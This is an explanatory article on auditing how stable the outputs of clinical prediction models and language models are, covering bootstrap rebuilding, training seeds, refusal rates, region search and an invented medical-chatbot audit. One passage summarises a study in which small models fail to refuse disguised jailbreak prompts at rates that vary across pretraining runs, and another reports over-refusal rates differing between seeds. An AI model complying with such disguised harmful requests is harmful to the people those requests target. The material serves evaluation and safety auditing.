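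That variance can also have two causes. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns some X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every one of these scans might be ambiguous, or half might clearly show a bone that needs a cast and the other half one that doesn't. One doctor's label per scan can't distinguish these cases, but two independent labels can, because doctors will disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

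Ahdritz and colleagues have the model predict a distribution of probabilities, such as "half of these scans are at 0% and half at 100%". The model is higher-order calibrated if, among all scans with the same prediction, the true probabilities follow that distribution. For yes-or-no labels, the variance then splits as it did earlier into within-prompt and between-prompt parts, with scans in place of prompts and doctors' labels in place of runs. If two doctors disagree on 20% of the scans with a 50% score, the within-scan variance is half of that, or 0.10. The total variance is 0.25, so the other 0.15 comes from differences between scans.

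Two labels per scan are enough for this split, but recovering the full distribution takes many more. Ahdritz and colleagues prove a bound that allows an average error in the probabilities of about 22 percentage points with five labels per scan, and 5 points with 100. They point out that the method can't work for health outcomes that happen only once per patient. An auditor of a language model has an advantage here, because they can run any prompt again.

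### What does not carry over to refusals

When a model refuses a request, it doesn't state a probability that could be compared with an event rate. A prompt's refusal rate is a probability, but it measures how often the model refuses, not how likely the request is to be harmful. No later event, such as a heart attack, settles whether the model was right to refuse.

If an auditor scored a model on how closely its refusal rates matched the share of experts who would refuse, the model would score well by being erratic on the requests that divide experts most. As in the earlier example of specialists who disagree about surgery, a model that matched the experts' split would refuse or comply at random on each run.

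An auditor can check the calibration of their own regression if it predicts the refusal rates of new prompts, because running those prompts supplies the outcomes. A calibration slope below 1 would mean the regression exaggerates the differences between prompts. The auditor can check the slope separately in each region that has enough different prompts.

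## Whether a retrained model would give the same person the same answer

Stability here means how little one person's prediction changes when someone rebuilds the model. Running the same model repeatedly doesn't measure this, since a logistic regression gives a patient the same risk every time a doctor enters the same data. If the researchers had recruited different patients, they would have built a different equation, and that patient's risk might have come out as 40% instead of 15%. The same problem arises when developers retrain a language model with new data or a new training seed.

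### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, studied this problem in an invented population where the average risk of a medical event is 0.5. Each person's true risk depends on a single measurement. The researchers drew 100 people at random and built a logistic regression from that measurement and ten irrelevant ones, using the LASSO, a method that shrinks coefficients and drops predictors that don't seem to help. They did this 1,000 times with fresh samples, then had every model predict the risks of the same 100,000 people. They compare the models at four levels:

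| Level | What should stay the same | Result with 100 people per model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction in the population | 0.42 to 0.58 in 95% of models |
| Distribution | How predictions are spread between 0 and 1 | Noticeably different in two example models |
| Subgroup | The average prediction in a group, here people with a low measurement | Mostly 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Individual | One person's prediction | 0.14 to 0.85 for someone with a true risk of about 0.5 |

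The individual range runs from the lowest to the highest of 1,000 predictions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 95% range for the mean. It is still alarming, because a patient gets a prediction from only one of these models and can't tell which.

A sample large enough to estimate the average risk precisely may be far too small to give stable predictions for individuals. A sample of 385 people estimates an overall risk of 0.5 to within 0.05, since 1.96 × √(0.25/385) = 0.05. Riley and Collins found that models trained on samples of that size had fairly stable calibration curves, but their predictions for the same person differed widely. Even when each model was trained on 5,000 people, predictions for someone with a true risk of 0.5 varied by about 0.1 in either direction.

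### Rebuilding a model from its own data

In practice, researchers have one dataset and don't know anyone's true risk. Riley and Collins recommend the bootstrap, which treats the dataset as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it:

1. Use the original model to predict the risk of each of the N patients in the dataset.
2. Draw N patients from the dataset at random, putting each one back after drawing, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
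3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step of the original procedure, including any selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of each of the original N patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Store each patient's original prediction together with all the new ones.
7. Plot and summarise the differences.

The main plot, called a prediction instability plot, has the original prediction on the horizontal axis and the new predictions on the vertical axis. Each patient appears as a column of points, and if the model were perfectly stable, every point would lie on the diagonal. Lines through the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles show the range that contains 95% of the new predictions.

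For a single summary number, the researchers take the average distance between a patient's new predictions and the original one:

mean absolute difference = average of |new prediction − original prediction|

If the original prediction is 0.20 and four new models give 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, they differ from it by 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, an average of 0.10. Averaging this over all patients gives a figure for the whole model. Riley and Collins call that figure the mean absolute prediction error, but it measures how much predictions change rather than how wrong they are, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.3 regardless of the data would score a perfect 0.

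They applied the method to data on 40,830 people who had a heart attack, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. With all the patients and seven predictors, the mean absolute difference was only 0.0027. With a random 300 patients it was 0.03, which is large when the average risk is 0.07, and the new predictions for someone with an original prediction of 0.5 ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. The mean difference was about 11 times larger in the smaller sample, which is close to what statistical theory predicts, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size and √(40,830/300) is about 12.

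The way researchers build the model matters too. These results are for the same seven predictors and 752 patients:

| Method | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.019 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees), default settings | 0.047 |
| Random forest with shallow trees | 0.019 |
| The same, with 300 of the patients set aside to recalibrate it | 0.045 |

The recalibration step was supposed to improve the predictions, but it left fewer patients for building the forest and made the result much less stable.

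For the LASSO model, the mean absolute difference was 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men. Riley and Collins consider this gap small and see no immediate concern about fairness. They point out that women had slightly higher predicted risks and that predictions close to zero tend to change less. An auditor could check this explanation by comparing men and women with similar predicted risks.

### Stable overall performance, unstable predictions

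The usual measures of performance can miss how much a person's prediction changes when a model is rebuilt. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built a model from 500 of the heart attack patients, 35 of whom died. Its AUC was 0.82, slightly above the 0.80 of a model built from all 40,830. When they rebuilt the smaller model from bootstrap samples, 95% of the AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.82. But for a patient with an original prediction of 0.2, the rebuilt models' predictions could range from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 when the models came from the full dataset.

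The AUC is stable because it averages over every pair of one patient who died and one who survived. With 35 deaths and 465 survivors, there are 16,275 pairs, and each survivor is in only 35 of them. If one survivor's prediction moved from 0.1 to 0.7, the AUC would therefore change by at most 0.002. When many predictions move at once, the gains and losses partly cancel.

### When a wide range matters

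Some instability doesn't affect the patient's treatment. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who consider prescribing statins when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. If a patient's range is 30% to 95%, nearly every rebuilt model would lead to the same treatment, so the wide range may be acceptable. A range of 5% to 30% is much narrower but crosses the threshold, so the treatment could depend on which patients the researchers happened to recruit.

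Riley and Collins measure this with a classification instability index, the share of rebuilt models that put a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. In the heart attack model built from 500 patients, with a threshold of 0.1, some patients with an original prediction of 0.2 fell below the threshold in 15% to 20% of the rebuilt models.

The threshold also affects how much data researchers need. The 2025 paper uses a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three risk factors: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse and a previous ulcer or amputation. The usual minimum sample, which is meant to estimate the overall risk well and limit overfitting, is 453 people. Keeping the 95% range around every person's predicted risk within 10 percentage points would take 9,126. But if doctors treat anyone with a risk above 6%, 453 people may be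 enough, because the model would have only about a 5% chance of placing someone with a true risk of 13% below the threshold. If the threshold were 20%, a model built from 453 people would be much more likely to put that person on the wrong side of it, and Riley and colleagues suggest 1,224 people. Classifications of people very close to a threshold will remain uncertain unless the sample is enormous.

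Ranges can be much wider for some groups than for others. For a planned model of kidney injury in intensive care, built from 795 patients, the expected 95% range had an average width of 0.13 for White patients, 0.24 for Black patients, 0.29 for Hispanic patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. The average chance of being on the wrong side of the threshold rose from 10% for White patients to 19% for Asian patients. These gaps are much larger than the one between men and women in the heart attack data. A developer who checked only the overall average width of 0.17 would miss them.

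The threshold can differ from person to person. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a predicted prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with other serious illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests. They also describe a man who would choose a biopsy at a risk of 5% or more. The original equation gave him 5.1%, but the average over the rebuilt models was 4.7%, which would reverse his decision. When a prediction is this close to the threshold, the model gives little reason to prefer either choice.

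### Models that differ only in their training seed

The bootstrap changes the data, but researchers can also keep the data fixed and change only the training seed, which determines things like the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

D'Amour and colleagues popularised the term "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. These models can behave differently in real use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* adds that behaviour can vary even from one training run to the next.

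Medical imaging was among their cases. A made-up example shows why an ordinary test can miss the problem. Suppose two models for reading eye scans differ only in their random seed, and 5% of the scans come from a rare type of camera. Both models are right 90% of the time on ordinary scans, but on scans from the rare camera one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Their overall accuracies are 90% and 89%, a gap that a test with 1,000 scans can't reliably detect.

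Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, looked at individual decisions instead. They trained 101 models on bootstrap samples of COMPAS, a dataset about whether people who have been arrested go on to reoffend. For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree. This is one minus the chance of disagreement used earlier, with models in place of repeated runs. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, which means that the models split almost evenly between the two answers.

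Self-consistency was almost the same across racial groups in the COMPAS dataset. In Old Adult, another common fairness dataset, it was lower for men than for women. Arbitrary decisions therefore sometimes, but not always, fall more heavily on one group.

Cooper and colleagues propose training many models, combining their predictions by vote, and giving no prediction when too few models agree. This improved both accuracy and consistency on the cases the system decided. Someone still has to decide the remaining cases, and if those are mostly from one group, that group will face more delays.

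### Training seeds in language models

Fine-tuned language models can also have nearly the same average accuracy across random seeds while their individual answers differ. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points, but two versions of the model disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 25%, so the versions mostly failed on the same questions. Some of the paper's other results look wrong. On the CB task, average accuracy was 98.8%, so two versions could disagree on at most 2.4% of the questions, but the reported figure is 8.4%.

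Larger models can vary much more. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three seeds gave scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the training data or method, so they withdrew several conclusions. The low-scoring version left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of the drop may be a failure to follow the format. All three versions reliably reasoned in Greek and wrote reasoning of similar length, which shows that a new seed can change one behaviour a lot while barely affecting others.

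They also calculated how many seeds a fair comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two training methods, each needs about 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)² training runs, where σ is the standard deviation of scores between seeds. With a σ of 4.4 points, that is about 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2. These numbers are rough because an estimate of σ from three runs is very imprecise (the 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7).

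Researchers rarely compare models fine-tuned with different random seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models that used three seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds on measures of refusal. The rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 percentage points between seeds, and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests by up to 2.3 points. If that pattern holds more widely, a retrained model's usefulness may be harder to predict than its safety, but two seeds are weak evidence.

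### Pretraining and refusals

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a new random seed at each stage changes which prompts a model refuses.

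They took 25 collections of pretraining text and three models pretrained on each, then gave every model the same safety training with two different seeds. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. Every model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request. The researchers then correlated the refusal rates of the prompts between pairs of models, with a correction for the noise that comes from having only 20 runs:

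| Pair of models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining text, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining text and run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run had a much larger effect on which prompts the model refused than a new post-training seed did, and changing the text as well made little further difference. Repeating one pretraining run with its original seed still produced models with an average correlation of only 0.844 across runs. Small rounding differences on the graphics chips can make two runs diverge, so recording the training seed isn't enough to recreate a model.

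Post-training seeds can still change how often a model refuses, despite the correlation of 0.984, because a correlation ignores any shift that affects all prompts equally. Two models could have a correlation of 1 even if one refused every prompt 10 percentage points less often. The post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse overall, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the text. This is compatible with the gap of nine percentage points that Fraser and colleagues found between fine-tuning seeds.

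These models are tiny by current standards, and the automatic grader missed many refusals. It estimated that the models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average, while a correction based on human checks lowered that to 28%. When people labeled the responses of four of the models, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own safety testing even if the developer changes nothing else. That seems sensible for larger models too, although the correlations may differ.

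### What an auditor can do without retraining

An outside auditor can rarely rebuild a model, so for a clinical model the simplest solution is to ask the developers for more than the final equation. Riley and colleagues list three things that would let others calculate the range of predictions for a new patient: all the bootstrap models, the estimated variances and covariances of the coefficients, or the original data and code.

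If the developers won't share any of these, the auditor can start with the published sample size. The heart attack model built from 500 patients had 35 deaths and eight predictors, which is about four deaths per predictor. Riley and colleagues recommend at least seven for that case, and the full dataset had 356 per predictor. This check takes a minute, but it can't show which patients have unstable predictions.

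For a logistic regression, the auditor can go further and estimate the range for each kind of patient. The method in the 2025 sample size paper relies on a simple relationship:

variance of a patient's predicted log odds = c / n

Here n is the number of patients used to build the model, and c depends on the patient's characteristics and on how common each combination of characteristics is. In the foot ulcer example, c is about 90 for someone with all three risk factors, whose true risk is 0.49. With 453 patients, the standard error of the log odds is √(90/453), or 0.45, which gives a 95% range of about 0.28 to 0.70. The auditor needs the equation and a reasonable idea of the mix of patients, but not the original data. The range will be too narrow if the developers also used the data to choose the predictors, because the formula treats that choice as fixed.

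An auditor who has data on new patients and their outcomes can plot a calibration curve with a confidence interval. The interval shows how precisely the auditor has estimated the event rate among people with the same score, but not what a rebuilt model would predict for any one of them.

No comparable formula exists for a chatbot. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) proposes a score for language models that make predictions from tables of data. The score uses small perturbations to estimate, from a single fine-tuned model, whether other equally good versions would make the same prediction. The model's confidence wasn't a reliable guide, because fine-tuned versions sometimes disagreed even where they should have been confident. The method may not work for refusals in free text.

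An auditor can also keep a fixed set of prompts, run each one repeatedly on every new release, and compare the refusal rates. Releases usually differ in more than their seed, so this measures the total change, not the effect of retraining alone. It might still reveal when a developer has switched to a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues could identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from 98% of the time, using only its refusal rates on 50 randomly chosen prompts. They showed this only for models with the same kind of post-training, so a commercial model would be harder to match if its developer had also changed the safety training.

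## Finding the inputs where a model is unstable

An auditor who has run every prompt several times can give each one a disagreement score, the share of run pairs whose outcomes differ. With five runs, the score is 0 if all five agree, 0.4 if they split four to one and 0.6 if they split three to two. It is harder to find a description, such as "dosing questions about children", that identifies unstable prompts both among those tested and among new ones.

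The auditor can write the descriptions in advance, build sets of nearly identical questions, or let an algorithm search the results for patterns. A freer search can find regions nobody expected, but it will also find more patterns due to chance.

### Groups fixed in advance

The simplest procedure is to list the kinds of request that matter, assign every prompt to one of them before running it, and average the scores in each group. Larsen did this with keyword categories. Copyright requests were unstable and had the highest compliance rate, at 45.9%. Larsen suggests that instability concentrates where it is unclear whether an answer would do harm. An auditor could test this by adding other categories with unclear boundaries.

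Groups like these already have names, and the auditor knows how many comparisons there will be. But *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that it is often hard to know beforehand which groups matter. A broad group can also hide a narrow problem. Suppose a fifth of the dosing questions about children leave out the child's weight. If two runs disagree 40% of the time on those and 5% of the time on the rest, the average for the whole group is only 12%.

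### Neighbourhoods of one question

An auditor can test a model more closely by varying the details of a single question. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson do this for programming with a benchmark called Turbulence. In one of its question templates, the task is to write a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list. Changing the positions gives a new question that should be about equally hard, and all the questions from one template form a neighbourhood.

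Turbulence has 60 templates with 100 questions each. The researchers gave every question to 22 models five times at the default temperature and five times at temperature 0, and software tested the 1.32 million answers. For each neighbourhood, Turbulence reports the share of answers that were right, the share of questions a model got right at least once, and the share it got right all five times. The second share minus the third is the share of questions the model got right only some of the time.

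They also sort the neighbourhoods into four categories. The results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were:

| Result in the neighbourhood | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer right | 13 | 26 |
| Some wrong answers, but every question right at least once | 26 | 10 |
| Some right answers, but at least one question wrong all five times | 19 | 21 |
| Every answer wrong | 2 | 3 |

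Setting the temperature to 0 removed many of the occasional failures, but in about 20 neighbourhoods the model still solved some questions and consistently failed on others. All 22 models had neighbourhoods like this at both temperatures. In one example, Llama-3.1-405B had to count the parts of a table that contain a given number of entries. It was right all five times when the number was 107 and wrong all five times when it was 111.

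Honarvar and colleagues suggest that this pattern may reveal a gap in the model's ability to generalise, but chance can also produce it. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each question in a neighbourhood, it will fail any particular question five times in a row with probability 1/32. Among 100 such questions, it has a 96% chance of failing at least one all five times. If its success rate is 80%, that chance is only 3%, so the pattern is stronger evidence of a gap where the model usually succeeds. An auditor can rerun the failed questions 20 more times to check whether the failures were due to chance.

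The method should also work outside programming. A medical auditor could vary the age and weight in a question about a child's dose and check whether the model states a dose for some versions but not others. The auditor first needs to check the template carefully, because a model can reasonably answer an ambiguous question in different ways. Two experienced programmers tried one question from each Turbulence template, and their answers led the researchers to reword ten templates and correct ten of the automatic tests.

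### Regions learned from the results

A decision tree needs a list of features for each prompt, such as whether it mentions a child or states a weight. The algorithm tries every feature and splits the prompts on the one that creates the largest difference in average disagreement between the resulting groups. It then repeats this within each group. Two splits might lead to "questions about children that don't state a weight", which is already a usable description. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists several programs that search for groups with high error rates, including SliceFinder, which looks for combinations of features. These programs could search for high disagreement instead.

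Clustering doesn't require a list of features. Software turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups prompts whose embeddings are close together. Someone then has to name the groups. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way to name clusters of statements that a model affirmed under some conditions and retracted under others. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4 the retracted statements in each cluster alongside similar statements that the model did not retract. Claude wrote a label and a possible explanation for each cluster, and the researchers merged labels that meant the same thing. Including the stable statements is a good idea because a label might otherwise describe the cluster's topic instead of what makes some of its statements unstable. The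 label is a hypothesis until someone tests it on new prompts.

An algorithm can also learn which prompts to treat as similar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, used this approach to find where models are over- or underconfident. The two errors can cancel out, so a model may look well calibrated overall. The researchers define a miscalibration field, which gives the expected gap between outcome and confidence for each input:

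δ(x) = expected value of (outcome − confidence) for input x

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so δ is negative where the model is overconfident. A single answer gives a poor estimate of δ, so the method averages the gaps of similar inputs, giving the closest ones the most weight. A small neural network learns the measure of similarity. Its training rewards local averages far from zero, so that it separates overconfident cases from underconfident ones. A penalty stops it from isolating each case, which would only reproduce the noise.

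They tested 12 models on four datasets, using 80% of each dataset to learn the field, 10% to choose settings and 10% for the final test. They then compared the calibration error in the overconfident and underconfident regions with the overall error. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, the error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. That region contained 41% of the test cases on average, so these are broad tendencies rather than failures on a small number of inputs.

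Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also checked how large a gap a search like this finds by chance. For six combinations, they shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data and repeated the whole search 20 times. The real gap was larger than the average shuffled gap in all six cases. For Qwen3-8B on a dataset of human preferences, however, the real gap was 0.135 and the average shuffled gap was 0.063, so almost half of the apparent gap could be a product of the search. The regions also depended somewhat on the training seed. For another model on the same data, two searches with different seeds agreed on the direction of the error for 79% of inputs.

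The field measures wrong confidence rather than disagreement between runs, but an auditor could map where a model is erratic by replacing the gap with each prompt's disagreement score. Naming a region on that map would still take work, because the learned similarity has no description in words.

### Attributing the variance to features

A location-scale model has a coefficient for each feature's effect on the spread. A neural network can capture more complicated effects, but it has no coefficients that an auditor can read. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offer a simple solution:

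1. Train a network to predict the mean outcome.
2. Add a second output for the variance and continue training on both.
3. Apply a standard explanation method to the variance output.

One such method, SHAP, estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction. Applied to the variance, it might show that a missing weight adds a lot to the predicted spread of a model's urgency scores, even if it has no effect on their average.

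The researchers tested this on 41,500 simulated cases with 75 features, five of which controlled the noise. Averaged over many cases, SHAP ranked those five above all the others. It was less accurate for individual cases, where on average 70% of its top five features were correct. In a separate test on real data about 1,599 red wines, disturbing the top-ranked features barely changed the quality of the variance predictions, whichever method ranked them. Iversen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data. Many audits will have only a few hundred prompts, so a location-scale model or a shallow tree is probably a better place to start.

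### Telling a real change from sampling noise

Suppose an auditor adds an irrelevant detail to a prompt and the answer changes. The detail may have caused the change, or the model may simply have sampled a different answer. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test that distinguishes the two:

1. Run the original prompt k times and the changed prompt k times.
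2. Turn the answers into embeddings. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original answers, and of every original answer with every changed one.
3. Measure how different these two sets of similarities are.
4. Mix all 2k answers together, divide them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this many times.

If the change had no effect, the real division should look like one of the random ones. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where B is the number of random divisions and c is the number that gave a difference at least as large as the real division did. If 9 of 999 did, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The test reuses the same answers for every division, so it needs no further runs of the model.

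In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4, but two of the four other roles, comedian and conference reviewer, did. Several smaller models reacted to medical roles. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust, but they made 72 comparisons, and at the 5% level about 3.6 of those would look significant by chance.

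Another experiment changed details in descriptions of patients at risk of heart disease. Some changes, such as a new cholesterol level, should have altered the advice, while others, such as a new name, should not have. Rauba and colleagues report in a conference poster that when the test allowed false alarms on 5% of the irrelevant changes, it detected only 23% of the relevant ones for Mistral 7B, the highest rate among the eight models. The models may have ignored the relevant changes, or the test may have needed more runs, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

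The test can also miss a change in how often a model refuses. Suppose a model refuses the original prompt half the time and the changed prompt every time, and that all refusals are alike and all other answers are alike. Two answers to the original prompt match half the time, and so do an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the changed one. The two sets of similarities therefore look the same, and the test will usually miss the change. Swapping the roles of the two prompts solves this, because answers to the changed prompt always match each other. For yes-or-no outcomes, comparing the refusal rates directly is simpler.

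### False alarms and the worst-looking region

Testing many regions creates false alarms. If 50 regions are all equally stable and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, 2.5 of them will look significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 regions needs a p-value below 0.001 to be flagged. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real problems harder to detect. By the usual sample-size formula, keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given difference takes about 2.2 times as much data. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/50 and so on, and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged regions to 5%. That may suit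 an auditor who plans to check every flagged region.

Even without a significance test, the region with the highest estimate will usually look worse than it is. Suppose two runs really disagree 10% of the time in all 50 regions, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of the 50 estimates will be about 17% on average, but fresh data from the same region will average 10%.

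A good remedy is to search for unstable regions on half of the prompts and confirm them on the other half. The auditor should split the prompts rather than the runs, because a region that happened to get unusually unstable prompts would look unstable again if the auditor reran the same prompts. *Measurement Under Selection* also requires proposing and validating a region in separate steps. If the auditor chose a few groups in advance, a Bonferroni correction on all the data may be enough. But after a tree or clustering algorithm has searched thousands of possible regions, nobody knows how many tests to correct for, so fresh prompts are much safer.

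### More prompts or more repeats

Running new prompts usually improves the precision of an average more than repeating old ones. For a general knowledge test, Messing recommends using all 170 remaining questions before trying new wordings. But an audit for disagreement between runs needs at least two runs per prompt, and the best number depends on what the auditor wants to know.

Suppose an auditor has 200 runs from a region where the model behaves like model C, refusing a fifth of the prompts half the time and always making the same decision on each of the rest. The true chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree, averaged over the prompts, is 10%.

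| Prompts × runs | Standard error of the disagreement rate | Chance that an unsettled prompt flips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 2 | 3.0 points | 50% |
| 50 × 4 | 3.1 points | 88% |
| 40 × 5 | 3.4 points | 94% |
| 20 × 10 | 4.5 points | 99.8% |

Four or five runs per prompt seem a good compromise. They estimate the region almost as precisely as two runs and reveal most of the individual prompts that are unstable. The exact number isn't critical. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs would widen the error bar on an average score by only 9% even if adding a new problem took a tenth of the resources at which five runs would be ideal.

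A pilot can help set the number of prompts. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) repeatedly draws samples of 4 to 128 prompts from a larger set and looks for the sample size beyond which the estimate of instability changes little.

Auditors can also decide which prompts to repeat as the results come in. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) does this to compare two systems. In a simulation, its method identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% when every prompt got the same number of runs. The method treats the prompts as a fixed set, so its results don't extend to new ones. It would suit an auditor studying particular prompts better than one who wants to generalise to a region of inputs.

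### An invented audit of a medical assistant

The following audit is invented. A clinic wants to use a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The auditor records whether each answer tells the patient to contact a doctor or pharmacist before doing anything else, and chooses eight regions in advance. Clinicians write 80 prompts for each region, and the auditor assigns 40 at random to a search half and 40 to a confirmation half. With five runs per prompt, the audit takes 3,200 runs. The search half gives these results:

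| Region | All five runs agree | Split 4 to 1 | Split 3 to 2 | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's doses | 22 | 9 | 9 | 22.5% |
| Drug interactions | 26 | 8 | 6 | 17.0% |
| Pregnancy | 33 | 4 | 3 | 8.5% |
| Test results | 33 | 5 | 2 | 8.0% |
| Mental health | 34 | 4 | 2 | 7.0% |
| Adults' doses | 35 | 3 | 2 | 6.0% |
| Skin problems | 35 | 4 | 1 | 5.5% |
| Chest pain | 38 | 2 | 0 | 2.0% |

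For children's doses, the rate is (9 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.6)/40, or 22.5%. The auditor compares each of the two regions with the highest rates with the other seven combined, counting each prompt as one observation. The p-value is about 0.001 for children's doses and 0.04 for drug interactions. Only the first is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/8, or about 0.006. But a false lead does little harm at this stage, so the auditor follows up on both regions.

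In the confirmation half, the auditor tests only those two regions, so the threshold is 0.05/2, or 0.025. The auditor compares them with the other six regions, whose disagreement rate in this half averages 7.0%.

| Region | Search half | Confirmation half | Difference from the other six (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's doses | 22.5% | 18.0% | 3 to 19 points higher | 0.009 |
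| Drug interactions | 17.0% | 8.5% | 5 points lower to 8 higher | 0.64 |

The instability finding held up for children's doses but not for drug interactions. Both rates fell, as expected for regions chosen because they looked bad. The auditor reports 18% for children's doses rather than the average of the two halves, which would still include the chance variation that made the region stand out. Drug interactions could still be less stable than the other regions, since the interval includes rates up to 8 points higher.

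The auditor then has the grader score the saved answers about children's doses again. Two gradings of the same answer disagree only 1% of the time, so inconsistent grading accounts for little of the 18%. The chatbot recommends contacting a professional about as often for children's doses as for the other regions, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem.

Most of the unstable prompts seem to leave out the child's weight. The auditor arrived at this narrower description by looking at the results, so it needs to be tested on new prompts. The auditor could write 40 new questions about children's doses, each with and without the weight, and run each version five times.

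### What the search will miss

No method can find a region that is missing from the test prompts. If one real question in 200 is about a child with kidney disease, a random sample of 300 questions has a 22% chance of containing none. Even one or two would be too few to form a region. Auditors can write more prompts about rare but dangerous situations, but someone has to think of those situations first. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports this limit for its own search, which depends on the chosen prompts and may miss rare failures or ones that only a hostile user would provoke.

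An auditor can also miss instability that is too rare to show up in a few repeats. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 1% of runs, five runs of a prompt will include no dangerous answers 95% of the time. Suppose an auditor runs 40 prompts five times each and sees no dangerous answers. If every prompt carries the same small risk, the 200 runs are reasonable evidence that the risk is below about 1.5% per answer. A risk just under that limit could still produce almost 150 dangerous answers a month in a region that gets 10,000 questions.

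The evidence is weaker if the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. If an auditor tests 40 prompts and sees no failures, about 7% of the region's prompts could still be dangerous. The auditor can lower that figure only by testing more prompts, not by repeating the same 40.

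## Using the results to approve and oversee a model

A clinic that finds its chatbot inconsistent about children's doses still has to decide whether patients can use it. It could set a release gate, a test result that a model has to reach before anyone uses it for a given purpose. Rabanser and colleagues suggest reliability thresholds for AI agents that act without a human check, and compare these thresholds to aircraft certification. They advise organisations to build tests for their own setting, so the clinic would have to set its own threshold.

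### Writing the gate

A usable gate names the region, what the tester repeats, the outcome, the limit and the number of runs. The clinic might set two limits:

- On new questions about children's doses, at the settings patients will get, two runs on the same question disagree at most 10% of the time about whether to contact a professional first.
- At most 1% of answers to such questions recommend a dangerous dose.

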